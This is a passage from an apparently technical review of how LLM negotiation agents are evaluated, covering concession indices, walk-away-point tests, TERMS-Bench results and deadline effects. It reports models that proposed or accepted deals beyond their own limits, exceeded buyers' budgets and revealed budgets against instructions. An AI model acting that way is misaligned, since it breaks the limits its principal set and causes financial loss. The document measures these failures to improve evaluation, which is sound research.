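| Tit for tat | 0.42 | 0.01 | Matcher |
| Boulware (e = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 | Inverter |
| Yushu (second in the competition) | 0.11 | 0.95 | Inverter |
| Agent K (first in the competition) | 0.12 | 0.18 | Competitor |

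Testing agents against two opponents reveals differences that an average would hide. Yushu and Agent K behave almost identically against an opponent that concedes, but Yushu concedes nearly everything to one that doesn't. The competition's top four all had rates of 0.20 or less against the steady conceder, so firmness toward soft opponents worked well in that field of rule-based programs.

The classification has two weaknesses. First, because the rate depends on the single most generous offer, a program that makes offers at random counts as extremely cooperative. Second, Boulware's rates of 0.14 and 1.00 make it look highly responsive, although it follows the clock and ignores its opponent. Its rate was low against the steady conceder because that opponent usually offered acceptable terms before Boulware's late concessions began. Against Hardliner, Boulware had to wait until the deadline,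 when it gave up everything. Comparing an agent's demands at the same moment in both negotiations avoids this error, since Boulware's demands would be identical.

### A rigidity index from a fitted curve

Shah and colleagues tried to capture rigidity in a single number. They computed it for their four models' self-play negotiations over the house and for the human negotiations from the original experiment. They objected that a power curve can only speed up or slow down, and cannot describe a negotiator who holds, then moves, then holds again. For that they used an S-shaped curve,

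y(x) = d + b·tanh(a·x − c)

where x is the round and y the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1. A buyer's fitted offers therefore start near d − b, rise fastest around round c/a and level off near d + b. The size of a determines how abrupt the rise is, b is half the total movement, and d is the centre of the curve. Shah and colleagues fitted buyers and sellers separately in each negotiation and reported medians.

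Their Concession-Rigidity Index is

1 − 1.32 / (|a|·T)

where T is the number of rounds. The quantity 1.32/|a| is the length, in rounds, of the steep middle part of the curve, between the two points where its slope changes fastest. About 58% of the movement happens there. (The equation they print for those points would give 1.76, but 1.32 is the right constant for the points they describe.) The index is therefore the fraction of the negotiation that lies outside the steep part. A second measure, burstiness, multiplies a by b to get the peak speed of concession. Both are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the fitted negotiations, so adding another model to the study could change every model's burstiness.

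The main results in free conversation were as follows, with prices in thousands of dollars.

| Negotiator | Median deal | Centre of buyer's curve | Centre of seller's curve | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 230.0 | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
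| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When the parties exchanged only numbers, the median deals were almost the same and no index changed by more than about 0.07. Burstiness differed more between buyers and sellers than between humans and models. In conversation, human and model sellers all scored between 0.47 and 0.51, while human buyers scored 0.39 and model buyers between 0.18 and 0.29. Attentive listening and probing questions made up 30% of the human tactics in the conversations and less than 5% of any model's. Two models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, invented outside options more often than people did (7% and 5% of the time, compared with 3%).

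The fitted centres do not support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that people open near the middle of the agreement range and models at its edge. The paper describes d in one place as the centre of a negotiator's offers and in another as the initial offer, but the human figures make sense only as centres. If d were the initial offer, the typical human buyer would have opened at $230,500, more than the typical seller asked. Heddaya and colleagues, who collected the human data, recorded early offers as low as $170,000 from buyers and as high as $270,000 from sellers. People who open far from the middle of the range and then meet at $230,000 can still have curves centred near the middle.

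The length of the negotiations raises another doubt. Shah and colleagues list 5.1 turns for the human negotiations with numbers only, but Heddaya and colleagues counted 29.2, so Shah and colleagues probably condensed or selected the data before fitting. This changes the index because T is in the formula. The human buyers' score of 0.60 in that setting would become 0.86 if the same curve stretched over 14.6 rounds, half of the 29.2 turns. When a negotiation does last only about five rounds, a curve with four adjustable parameters can closely fit almost any sequence of offers, even if the negotiator wasn't following an S-shape.

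### What the index does with extreme negotiators

A good test of an index is to compute it for negotiators whose behaviour nobody would dispute. Three such buyers and the invented one appear below, all with a limit of $235,000 and the same opening demand.

| Buyer | Offers (thousands) | Share conceded | Moves without a concession | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 226, 226, 226, 226, 226 | 0% | 100% | 0, or undetermined |
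| Gives up everything at once | 226, 226, 235, 235, 235 | 100% | 75% | Close to 1 |
| Gives up everything steadily | 226, 228.25, 230.5, 232.75, 235 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Invented buyer | 226, 226, 228, 229, 229 | 33% | 50% | 0.95 or more |

The fitted curve for the buyer who never moves must be flat, which happens whenever a or b is zero. If a is near zero, the formula gives a large negative number, which becomes 0 when the index is limited to the 0 to 1 range that Shah and colleagues state. A score near 0 means "flexible", so this buyer is rated as fully flexible despite never conceding. If b is zero, a can take any value, and the score depends on where the fitting program stopped. The steady conceder also scores 0, because an S-curve best approximates a straight line when a is very small and b is very large.

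The buyer who jumps to its limit in one step has a very large a and scores close to 1, which means "rigid", even though it conceded everything it could. The invented buyer scores nearly as high. With a = 5, the curve passes within a dollar of all five of its offers, giving an index of 0.95, and larger values of a fit even better. Yet this buyer returned half of every concession it received from the first seller above.

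This flaw probably explains the strangest number in the results, GPT-4.1-mini's index of 0.008 as a buyer. Its concession curve was centred on $225,000, which was also the median deal price and the best price a buyer could get from a seller that respects its limit. Shah and colleagues describe the curve as the flattest of all and read the score as over-compliance, but a buyer that stays near $225,000 until the seller reaches that price has conceded almost nothing.

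The sellers' scores in the same deals support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1-mini's sellers made offers centred on $228,000 and typically settled at $225,000, their walk-away point, yet their index was 0.58. GPT-4o-mini's sellers also typically sold at their walk-away point, yet their index of 0.74 classed them as more "rigid" than human sellers. Shah and colleagues also ran trials without details of the house. They call GPT-4.1-mini's buyers in those trials rigid because their burstiness was low and, a few lines later, fully flexible because their index was 0.

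The published medians are not quite enough to tell whether the curve is level or gently rising. Over five rounds, an index of 0.008 implies an a of about 0.27, which makes the curve almost straight in either case. The span b would distinguish the two, but the results tables omit it.

Shah and colleagues also describe the index in words, as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer. This is a different and better measure because it gives 100% to the buyer who never moves and 0% to the steady conceder, as expected. But it still gives 75% to the buyer who capitulates in one step, so it too needs to be reported with the share conceded.

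The paper's appendix offers a revised index. It divides the speed of concession at each moment by the peak speed, and the score is the share of the negotiation in which the result is not above a threshold such as 10%. This guarantees a score between 0 and 1 whenever there is some movement. But a buyer that barely moves at a constant speed is always at its peak speed, so it scores 0, while a buyer that gives up everything at once still scores close to 1. The span b cancels out when the speed is divided by its peak, so a larger b does not lower the revised index, as the appendix states it does, and the index cannot distinguish a concession of $10 from one of $10,000.

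### Leverage and the six power scenarios

In the part of the study that varied bargaining power, the median prices are more informative than the index. These are the medians, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts included details of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
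| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models settle on fixed points regardless of leverage. This describes GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini fairly well. The o4-mini prices do change with leverage, but often in the wrong direction, with strong buyers paying the full $235,000. Shah and colleagues do not mention that GPT-4.1-mini responded sensibly to the buyer's leverage. Its price was $230,000 when the buyer was strong, $232,500 when the buyer was neutral and $233,800 when the buyer was weak, whatever the seller's strength. These prices are medians reported without any measure of spread, so it is unclear how reliable the differences of $2,500 and $1,300 are.

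When the prompts left out the details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini both had a median price of $225,000 in all six scenarios. Describing the house and its neighbours moved GPT-4.1-mini's price by $5,000 to $8,800, more than any change in leverage did, so whether this model counts as rigid depends on what else is in its prompt.

The index again gives conflicting results. With house details, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 when strong and 0.54 when weak, which looks like holding firmer from a stronger position. Without house details, the pattern reversed, and it scored 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

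The paper's broader claim, that better models do not negotiate better, rests on four small models from one company, and newer evidence contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models against simulated counterparts. GPT-4o-mini captured 19% of the surplus on average, while the other 12, mostly frontier systems of 2026, captured 52% to 69%. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible.

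### Which measures to report together

Opening demand and concessions need separate figures because one can change without the other. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers' first offers were almost identical in English and Korean, and the small difference was compatible with zero. Yet in Korean the sellers conceded considerably more and the buyers slightly less, and the two sides finished closer together. The average price among completed deals was much lower in Korean, but this comparison is misleading because the choice of language also changed which negotiations reached a deal.

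The size of the first concession is worth reporting along with the number of refusals. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* provides evidence for this from games in which one agent holds money and another tries to persuade it to hand some over.

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), holders whose first concession was $5 or less gave away everything in only 4% of games. The timing of the first concession mattered much less than its size. Holders who first conceded on the opening turn lost 38.5% of their money on average, and those who first conceded later lost 41.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave away just 10.8% of its money overall, although it refused on only 27% of first turns. Its first-turn concessions averaged $4.53.

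An average can also be far from almost every individual result. In the same games, the holder gave nothing 47% of the time, everything 11% of the time, and more than half but not all of the money only 3% of the time. A histogram of the share conceded would show this pattern, which a mean would hide.

For each agent and role, a useful report gives the median opening demand, the distribution of the share conceded (with acceptances included and withdrawals listed separately), the share of moves without a concession, the size of the first concession, and the reciprocity slope. It also gives the impasse rate, because an agent that refuses to concede can make the same offers as one whose counterparts agree before it has to. Zhang and colleagues combined the path of an agent's offers, how often the agent was the one to accept, and how much it gained from its deals to distinguish agents that open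 high and hold, agents that open high and give way, and agents that simply accept or refuse.

No single index can replace this set of measures, because opposite behaviours can produce the same score, as they did for the buyer who never moved and the one who steadily gave up everything. Publishing the raw offers takes little effort and guards against a badly chosen measure. With the offers from GPT-4.1-mini's 100 negotiations, anyone could check in minutes whether its buyers kept their offers fixed or raised them gradually.

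## Testing whether an agent respects its walk-away point

A record of offers contains at most one acceptance per negotiation, so it shows little about which prices an agent would accept. Those prices matter more to the principal than how fast the agent concedes, because conceding too fast only reduces a gain, while accepting terms beyond the walk-away point causes a loss.

### Estimating the acceptance threshold

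The direct way to learn what an agent would accept is to offer it random prices. Once in each negotiation, the experimenter replaces the scripted counterpart's next offer with a randomly drawn price and records whether the agent accepts. For a house seller with a limit of $225,000, prices from $220,000 to $235,000 would cover both losses and gains. A logistic regression then fits an S-shaped curve to the answers:

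P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·g)))

The variable g is the agent's gain over its walk-away point in thousands of dollars, which is negative for a losing offer. The intercept a sets the chance of acceptance at the walk-away point, and the slope b sets how fast that chance rises with the price. The chance passes 50% where a + b·g = 0, so the threshold is g = −a/b.

With an intercept of −2 and a slope of 1, the threshold is $227,000, which is $2,000 above the walk-away point of $225,000. The curve gives about a 5% chance of acceptance at $224,000, 12% at $225,000 and 88% at $229,000. So an agent whose threshold is above its walk-away point may still accept some offers below that point. An agent with an intercept of −8 and a slope of 4 has the same threshold but would accept fewer than one in 100,000 offers of $224,000.

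A logistic curve never quite reaches zero, so the 5% may come from the curve's shape rather than the agent's behavior. Evaluators should also count how many losing offers the agent accepted. If it refused all 200 such offers, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 3/n approximation for a 95% upper limit. Offers at exactly the walk-away point belong in neither count. *PieArena* notes that a party that gains nothing from a deal may rationally prefer to walk away because of risk, effort or reputation.

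With the first curve above, 200 offers spread evenly between $220,000 and $235,000 would locate the threshold to within about $540 either way. If an agent accepts every price above some level and none below it, the regression has no finite slope, and the evaluator can instead report the highest price the agent refused and the lowest it accepted.

A refusal in the middle of a negotiation is ambiguous, because an agent that turns down $226,000 may just expect a better offer next round. The test should therefore make some of the random offers final and tell the agent which ones are. An agent that cares only about the client's gain should accept any final offer above the limit.

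### Why the prices have to be random

Fitting the curve to offers that arise naturally is easier but can give a false threshold, because those offers depend on the round and on what the agent has already done. Suppose a scripted buyer offers $226,000 and adds $1,000 each round, while a seller agent refuses everything for four rounds and then accepts whatever comes in the fifth. The agent refuses offers from $226,000 to $229,000 and accepts $230,000, so its threshold appears to be about $229,500, even though price had no influence on its decision. Testing it with random prices would show that it accepts $221,000 in round five just as readily.

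Natural offers also differ between agents, even when the counterpart follows identical rules. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, compared the average offers that 13 seller agents received from the scripted buyer on a 100-point price scale. The standard deviation across agents was 0.8 points in round 2 but reached as much as 12 by round 9. By then the easier negotiations had ended, and each agent was left with a different set of hard ones.

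The message that accompanies a random offer should not depend on the price either. If low prices always came with curt messages, the experimenter could not tell whether the agent refused because of the price or the tone.

### Accepting, proposing and revealing

An agent can fail to protect its walk-away point by accepting a losing deal, proposing one, or telling the counterpart where its limit is. A seller with a limit of $225,000 who asks for $223,000 will take a loss unless the buyer refuses. Revealing the limit doesn't cause a loss by itself, but it tends to pull the price toward that limit, as it probably did for the sellers in Shah and colleagues' self-play negotiations. A score based only on completed deals misses every disclosure and every losing proposal that the counterpart refused.

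To count disclosures, an evaluator has to compare what the agent said with its true limit. In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller rejected $23.30, saying its cost was higher, and later claimed that $26 was below its cost too. It would have gained $3.60 at $26, so its cost was $22.40 and both claims were false. A program that searched for phrases like "my cost" would have counted a disclosure, but the seller had bluffed and then rejected a price that would have benefited both sides.

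### Cases with no agreement range

Suppose the seller's limit is $235,000 and the buyer's is $225,000. A sale at $230,000 costs each side $5,000. A sale at $224,000 costs the seller $11,000 and gains the buyer $1,000. Any deal harms at least one side, and comparing the price with the two limits shows which. Cases like this, with no agreement range, are therefore the cleanest test of whether agents respect their limits. When a range exists, a seller who accepts a small gain may be soft or may be sensibly avoiding an impasse, but no view about risk or patience can justify a deal when there is no range.

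If the counterpart is a script that never crosses its own limit, any deal is the tested agent's mistake, but the test is also less sensitive. The scripted buyer in this example would never pay more than $225,000, so a deal requires the seller agent to lose at least $10,000. An agent willing to lose only $2,000 would pass every time. Evaluators should therefore make the gap between the limits narrow in some cases, and count losing proposals as well as losing deals.

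### What TERMS-Bench found

TERMS-Bench is the largest test of this kind. An agent negotiates a single price, as buyer or seller, with a scripted counterpart whose walk-away point, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden from it. The counterpart's acceptance rule resembles the curve above, but with a hard cut-off at its walk-away point. It rejects any offer worse than that point and accepts others with a probability that depends on the price, its urgency, the time left and how the agent has been conceding. GPT-5.2 writes the counterpart's messages but does not influence its decisions.

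The script has six versions, which Zhang and colleagues call families. Four of them differ in whether the counterpart's prices depend mainly on its own type or react strongly to the agent's recent offers, and in whether its wording reveals its stance.

| Family | Prices | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Depend mainly on its type | Reveals its stance |
| Taciturn | Depend mainly on its type | Neutral |
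| Expressive | React strongly to the agent | Reveals its stance |
| Strategic | React strongly to the agent | Neutral |
| Stochastic | Very noisy | Weakly informative |
| Adversarial | Hardball | Applies pressure |

Each family appeared in three regimes: one with an agreement range, one with the same range but a counterpart in more of a hurry, and one with no range. Each combination had 100 negotiations, balanced by role and by who opened, for a total of 1,800 cases per agent. Of these, 1,200 had a range and 600 did not. The software drew the limits and hidden types from fixed random numbers, so every agent faced the same cases.

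The 13 models reached one deal in 7,800 negotiations without a range. Qwen3.6-Plus made that deal, so its false-agreement rate was 0.17%, and the rate for the other twelve models was zero. The fuller results are more mixed than this measure, which on its own would make current models appear to respect their limits almost perfectly.

| Model | Share of surplus | Deals closed when possible | Cases with a losing offer or acceptance (of 1,800) | No-range cases the agent ended itself |
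|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0 | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 24 | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 1 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 11 | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 37 | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 27 | 44.3% |
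| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0 | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0 | 18.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 1 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0 | 100% |

Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1 crossed their own limits in 37, 27 and 24 cases, all of them cases where no deal could satisfy both sides' limits. That is 6.2%, 4.5% and 4.0% of such cases. Accepting an offer would have closed the deal, so apart from Qwen's one agreement, these must have been losing proposals that the counterpart rejected. The agents avoided a loss because the gap between the two limits was larger than the amount by which they crossed their own. If the counterpart's limit had been slightly better, some of the same offers would have led to losing deals.

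Most agents also rarely ended a negotiation themselves when no deal could meet both sides' limits. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5.7% of these cases, and in nearly all the others the scripted counterpart walked out. Claude Opus 4.6 never crossed its limit while it waited, so this is not a failure by the standard used here. But because the counterpart is scripted to leave eventually, TERMS-Bench cannot show how these agents would behave against one that keeps pressing.

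GPT-4o-mini correctly ended all 600 negotiations that had no bargaining range, but it also refused 574 of the 1,200 possible deals. A score based only on avoiding bad deals would have placed it, the weakest bargainer in the study, level with the best.

The share of surplus is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement rate of 99.3% and an average share of 69.9%, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had 99.9% and 52.3%, so almost all of the difference between them comes from price. Zhang and colleagues also computed what a near-optimal strategy would earn if it were designed with knowledge of the script's rules. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 77% and 76% of that amount, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share per deal as sellers than as buyers, although none closed more deals as a seller.

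The wording of the counterpart's messages reduced what agents earned. All 13 models captured 1 to 7 percentage points less surplus from counterpart families whose wording revealed their stance, even though that information should have helped the models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the messages, the share per deal rose by 4 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

Bargaining firmly and respecting one's limit were separate abilities. GLM-5.1 took the largest share of each deal it closed, 72.1%, yet only two models crossed their limits more often. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro settled quickly and on poor terms, but crossed its limit only once.

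The test made it easy for agents to respect their limits. They received the walk-away point as a hard constraint, and when the counterpart had an offer pending, the software gave them the exact gain or loss from accepting it. A model therefore only had to avoid accepting when that number was negative. The near-zero false-agreement rate shows that most models can follow such a rule, but not whether they would refuse a losing deal without it.

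The rules also allowed an agent's offers to move only toward the counterpart, so an agent that had asked for too little could not correct itself. If it kept bargaining where no deal was possible, it could only repeat its last offer or move closer to its own limit, and then past it. This restriction may have produced some of the losing proposals. A test that let agents withdraw offers would show whether they notice and correct such mistakes.

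Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with prices based on 831 Amazon products, and none of the 11 models they ran made a false agreement. The rules and the displayed gain were the same, so this extends the result to realistic prices but doesn't show whether it holds under harder conditions.

### Budgets in consumer purchases

An earlier experiment found far more violations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and real estate in every pairing. The prompts told buyers not to exceed their budget and sellers not to go below the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 120% of the list price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. For a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596, the lowest budget was about $17,277. At that budget there is no agreement range, so any sale puts the buyer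 over budget, the seller below cost, or both.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These percentages understate the problem because they include the two highest budget levels, which no buyer ever exceeded. If the five levels were equally common, the rate over the other three was about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini. Zhu and colleagues also write that both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 exceeded their budgets in over 10% of cases, but their table gives 6.25% for GPT-3.5.

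The smallest rates may be unreliable because the agents bargained in free text and GPT-4o decided whether they had reached a deal and at what price. A few misreadings could account for a rate of half a percent, but such errors are unlikely to explain 11.76%.

Some buyers also paid more than the list price, mostly when they had the largest budget. Often the seller had asked what the buyer could spend, then quoted a price near the figure the buyer gave. Only the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided paying above list price. Zhu and colleagues regard disclosing the budget as a breach of instructions. A condensed version of the buyer's prompt includes a line against revealing the budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in the appendix omits it, so some of these buyers may never have received that instruction.

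An agent can overpay in this way without exceeding its budget, so a principal who sets only a budget has not told the agent when to walk away. The Camry buyer can spend up to 120% of the list price, or $32,394. If another dealer sells the same car at the list price of $26,995, a deal at $30,000 is within budget but $3,005 worse than walking away.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers accepting as soon as the price fell below their budget. That probably explains part of the gap, but a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within it, so some of the gap would appear even if every buyer bargained equally hard.

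Newer models do better, but the improvement is hard to measure because the tests differ. In 2024, Deng and colleagues' Gemini 1.0 Ultra agents made deals in about 5% of cases where no price suited both sides, against one in 7,800 for the TERMS-Bench models. The failure still occurs, though the following examples don't show how often. In *Who Should Know What?*, Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss, although it knew its own value or cost. In another conversation from that paper, two GPT-5.1 agents both knew that a mutually profitable price existed, but the buyer accepted $55, a safeguard blocked the trade, and both received nothing.

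### Softness, arithmetic or the prompt

An agent may accept a losing deal because it gives in too easily, because it miscalculates its gain, or because its prompt rewards closing a deal. Zhu and colleagues' prompts forbade exceeding the budget but also described the agent as "aiming to complete the transaction". An agent with a budget of $17,277 cannot satisfy both instructions if the seller will not go below $21,596.

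Calculation matters more when an agent has to work out its own limit. Zhang and colleagues ran a commercial version of TERMS-Bench in which a merchant buys stock for resale and has to cover delivery costs and a fixed overhead. Suppose the merchant buys 10 units that resell for $20 each, with delivery costing $3 per unit and an overhead of $50. If the merchant ignores the overhead, any price below $17 per unit looks profitable. Counting the overhead lowers the limit to $12, so buying at $15 per unit loses $30 in total.

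GPT-4o-mini never crossed its limit in the main test, but as a merchant in the commercial test it lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed, even though it walked away from 66% of negotiations. Being too cautious and still losing money often looks more like miscalculation than willingness to give in, since an agent that gave in easily would have walked away less often. However, the commercial test changed several things at once, so comparing the two tests cannot settle which explanation is right.

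To separate the causes, an experimenter can make the same losing offers under four conditions. The software either displays the gain from accepting or leaves the agent to calculate it, and the prompt either encourages closing a deal or is neutral. The invented acceptance rates below show how to read the results.

| | Prompt encourages closing | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calculates its gain | 12% | 9% |
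| Software displays the gain | 4% | 1% |

Displaying the gain lowers the rate by 8 points under either prompt, so miscalculation causes most of these losing deals. The instruction to close adds 3 points. The remaining 1% is the best estimate of softness, because it occurs even when the agent can see the loss and has no instruction to close. If the rate stayed near 12% in all four conditions, softness would be the main explanation.

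By the formula used earlier for impasse rates, 200 losing offers per condition are enough to detect the 8-point difference. Detecting the prompt's 3-point effect requires about 420 losing offers per condition when the software displays the gain and over 1,600 when it does not.

Offers above the limit help show why an agent accepts offers below it. An agent that miscalculates should also refuse some profitable offers, which flattens its acceptance curve. A soft agent has a lower threshold, so it accepts offers more often at every price. If two agents accept $224,000 equally often, comparing how often they refuse $230,000 will help distinguish miscalculation from softness. An agent that miscalculates needs a calculator, or software that blocks losing deals, while a soft agent needs a different model or firmer instructions.

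## Separating firmness from the effect of deadlines

An agent that refuses a profitable offer late in a negotiation may be holding out for a better one, or it may not have noticed that time is running out. An impasse rate counts both cases, so it means little without the time limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT in late 2025, negotiate a job offer. In one version of the test, the copies failed to agree in 99% of negotiations with a 30-second limit, 17% with a 60-second limit, and none with a two-minute limit.

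### Four ways a negotiation can end

A test record should sort every negotiation by how it ended.

| Ending | What happened | What it suggests about firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | One side accepted the other's offer | Depends on the terms |
| Deliberate exit | One side ended the talks or took its outside option | That side preferred no deal to the terms it expected |
| Limit reached | The rounds or the time ran out | Nothing by itself |
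| Invalid action | The software could not process a reply, or the rules forbade it | Nothing |

The record should also show which side left when a negotiation ends in an exit. Invalid actions should have a separate count, because an agent that formats an acceptance wrongly was trying to make a deal.

Suppose an agent negotiates 100 times, with an agreement range in every negotiation, and gets 60 deals, 10 exits and 30 time-outs. Its impasse rate is 40% if time-outs count as impasses. If the evaluator drops them, the rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. A second agent gets 75 deals, 20 exits and 5 time-outs, so its rate is 25% with time-outs and 21% without them. The first agent therefore looks firmer than the second only if time-outs count.

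Under this limit, the principal ended up without a deal 40% of the time, but that figure is a poor measure of firmness. Excluding the time-outs is no better, because it assumes that the 30 unfinished negotiations would have split between deals and exits in the same proportion as the finished ones. With more time, anywhere from none to all of the 30 might have ended in deals, so the results show only that between 10% and 40% of negotiations would have ended without one. Narrowing this range would require longer negotiations.

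### People often settle at the last moment

An unfinished negotiation between people is often close to agreement. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements in bargaining experiments bunch just before the deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that this pattern was more consistent across bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome. It also cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Stopping such negotiations slightly early would make many eventual deals look like impasses.

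### A job negotiation against the clock

AI agents may not speed up in this way, because a language model has no built-in clock. In Sehgal and colleagues' main experiment, one copy of the model played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate. They negotiated seven issues, including salary, start date and vacation, and each had a private table of points. The start date mattered more to the manager and vacation more to the candidate, so both could gain by trading one for the other. Either side could leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points. The best package was worth a combined 23,800 points, compared with 9,000 if they failed to agree.

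The time limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software deducted the time it would take to speak each message at 150 words a minute, so a 100-word message used up 40 seconds. Both agents learned the limit and this rule at the start. In one condition they received no further information about time, and in the other they saw at each turn how many seconds were left.

| Time limit | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, time left shown |
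|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 300 seconds | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| 360 seconds | 11 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Total | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

A shortage of messages cannot explain why the agents reached only 12 deals under the time limit. They exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and when Sehgal and colleagues limited messages instead of time, five were enough for a deal in 99 of 100 negotiations. Limits of six to nine messages led to deals in 98% to 100% of negotiations. An evaluator could thus have reported an impasse rate of 96% or 1% for the same model and task, depending on whether time or messages were limited.

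All five failures under the message limits were deliberate exits. Sehgal and colleagues do not say how many of the 288 failures in the condition with the limit stated once were also deliberate exits. Most were probably time-outs, since the model so rarely exited deliberately when it could count messages.

The average joint value of the first offers was nearly the same in both conditions, at 20,088 points when the agents knew only the time limit and 20,046 when they saw the time left. However, joint value doesn't measure how much an agent demanded for itself. Moving the salary from $44,000 to $30,000 shifts 4,800 points from the candidate to the manager and leaves the total unchanged.

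A logistic regression on 4,195 offers provides better evidence, since it controls for each offer's value to the recipient. Showing the time left multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.38. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient multiplied them by 2.01, so showing the clock had the same effect as raising the offer by about 2,650 points (ln 6.38 / ln 2.01 = 2.65). In a test that hides the clock, an agent's acceptance threshold could appear too high by that amount, which is more than half the value of the outside option.

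The agents may have needed a prompt to act more than they needed the exact time. In another condition, each message carried the reminder "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" without stating the time left, and this produced more deals than the countdown did. But the reminder appeared from the first reply onward, however much time was left. An agent could also take it as an instruction to settle, so a plain countdown is safer for measuring firmness.

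### Other reminders and other models

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two more prompts on three models. One repeated the total time limit at every turn without saying how much time was left. The other told the agents to estimate the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged. Each batch had its own comparison groups, and each percentage is based on 300 negotiations.

| Model | Added prompt | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, with added prompt | Deals, time left shown |
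|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeats the limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Asks for an estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeats the limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Asks for an estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeats the limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Asks for an estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of negotiations when it knew only the limit, but only 21% to 60% when it also had to estimate the time. No single reminder makes deadlines equally clear to every model, so a ranking of models by impasse rate can depend on which reminder the evaluator uses.

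With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 32% of negotiations in the original experiment but 23% to 24% in May. That name does not refer to a fixed version of the model, so evaluators should run conditions in the same period if they want to compare them.

The original experiment covered ten model configurations. The message counts and lengths below are averages from the condition with the limit stated once.

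| Model | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 106 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
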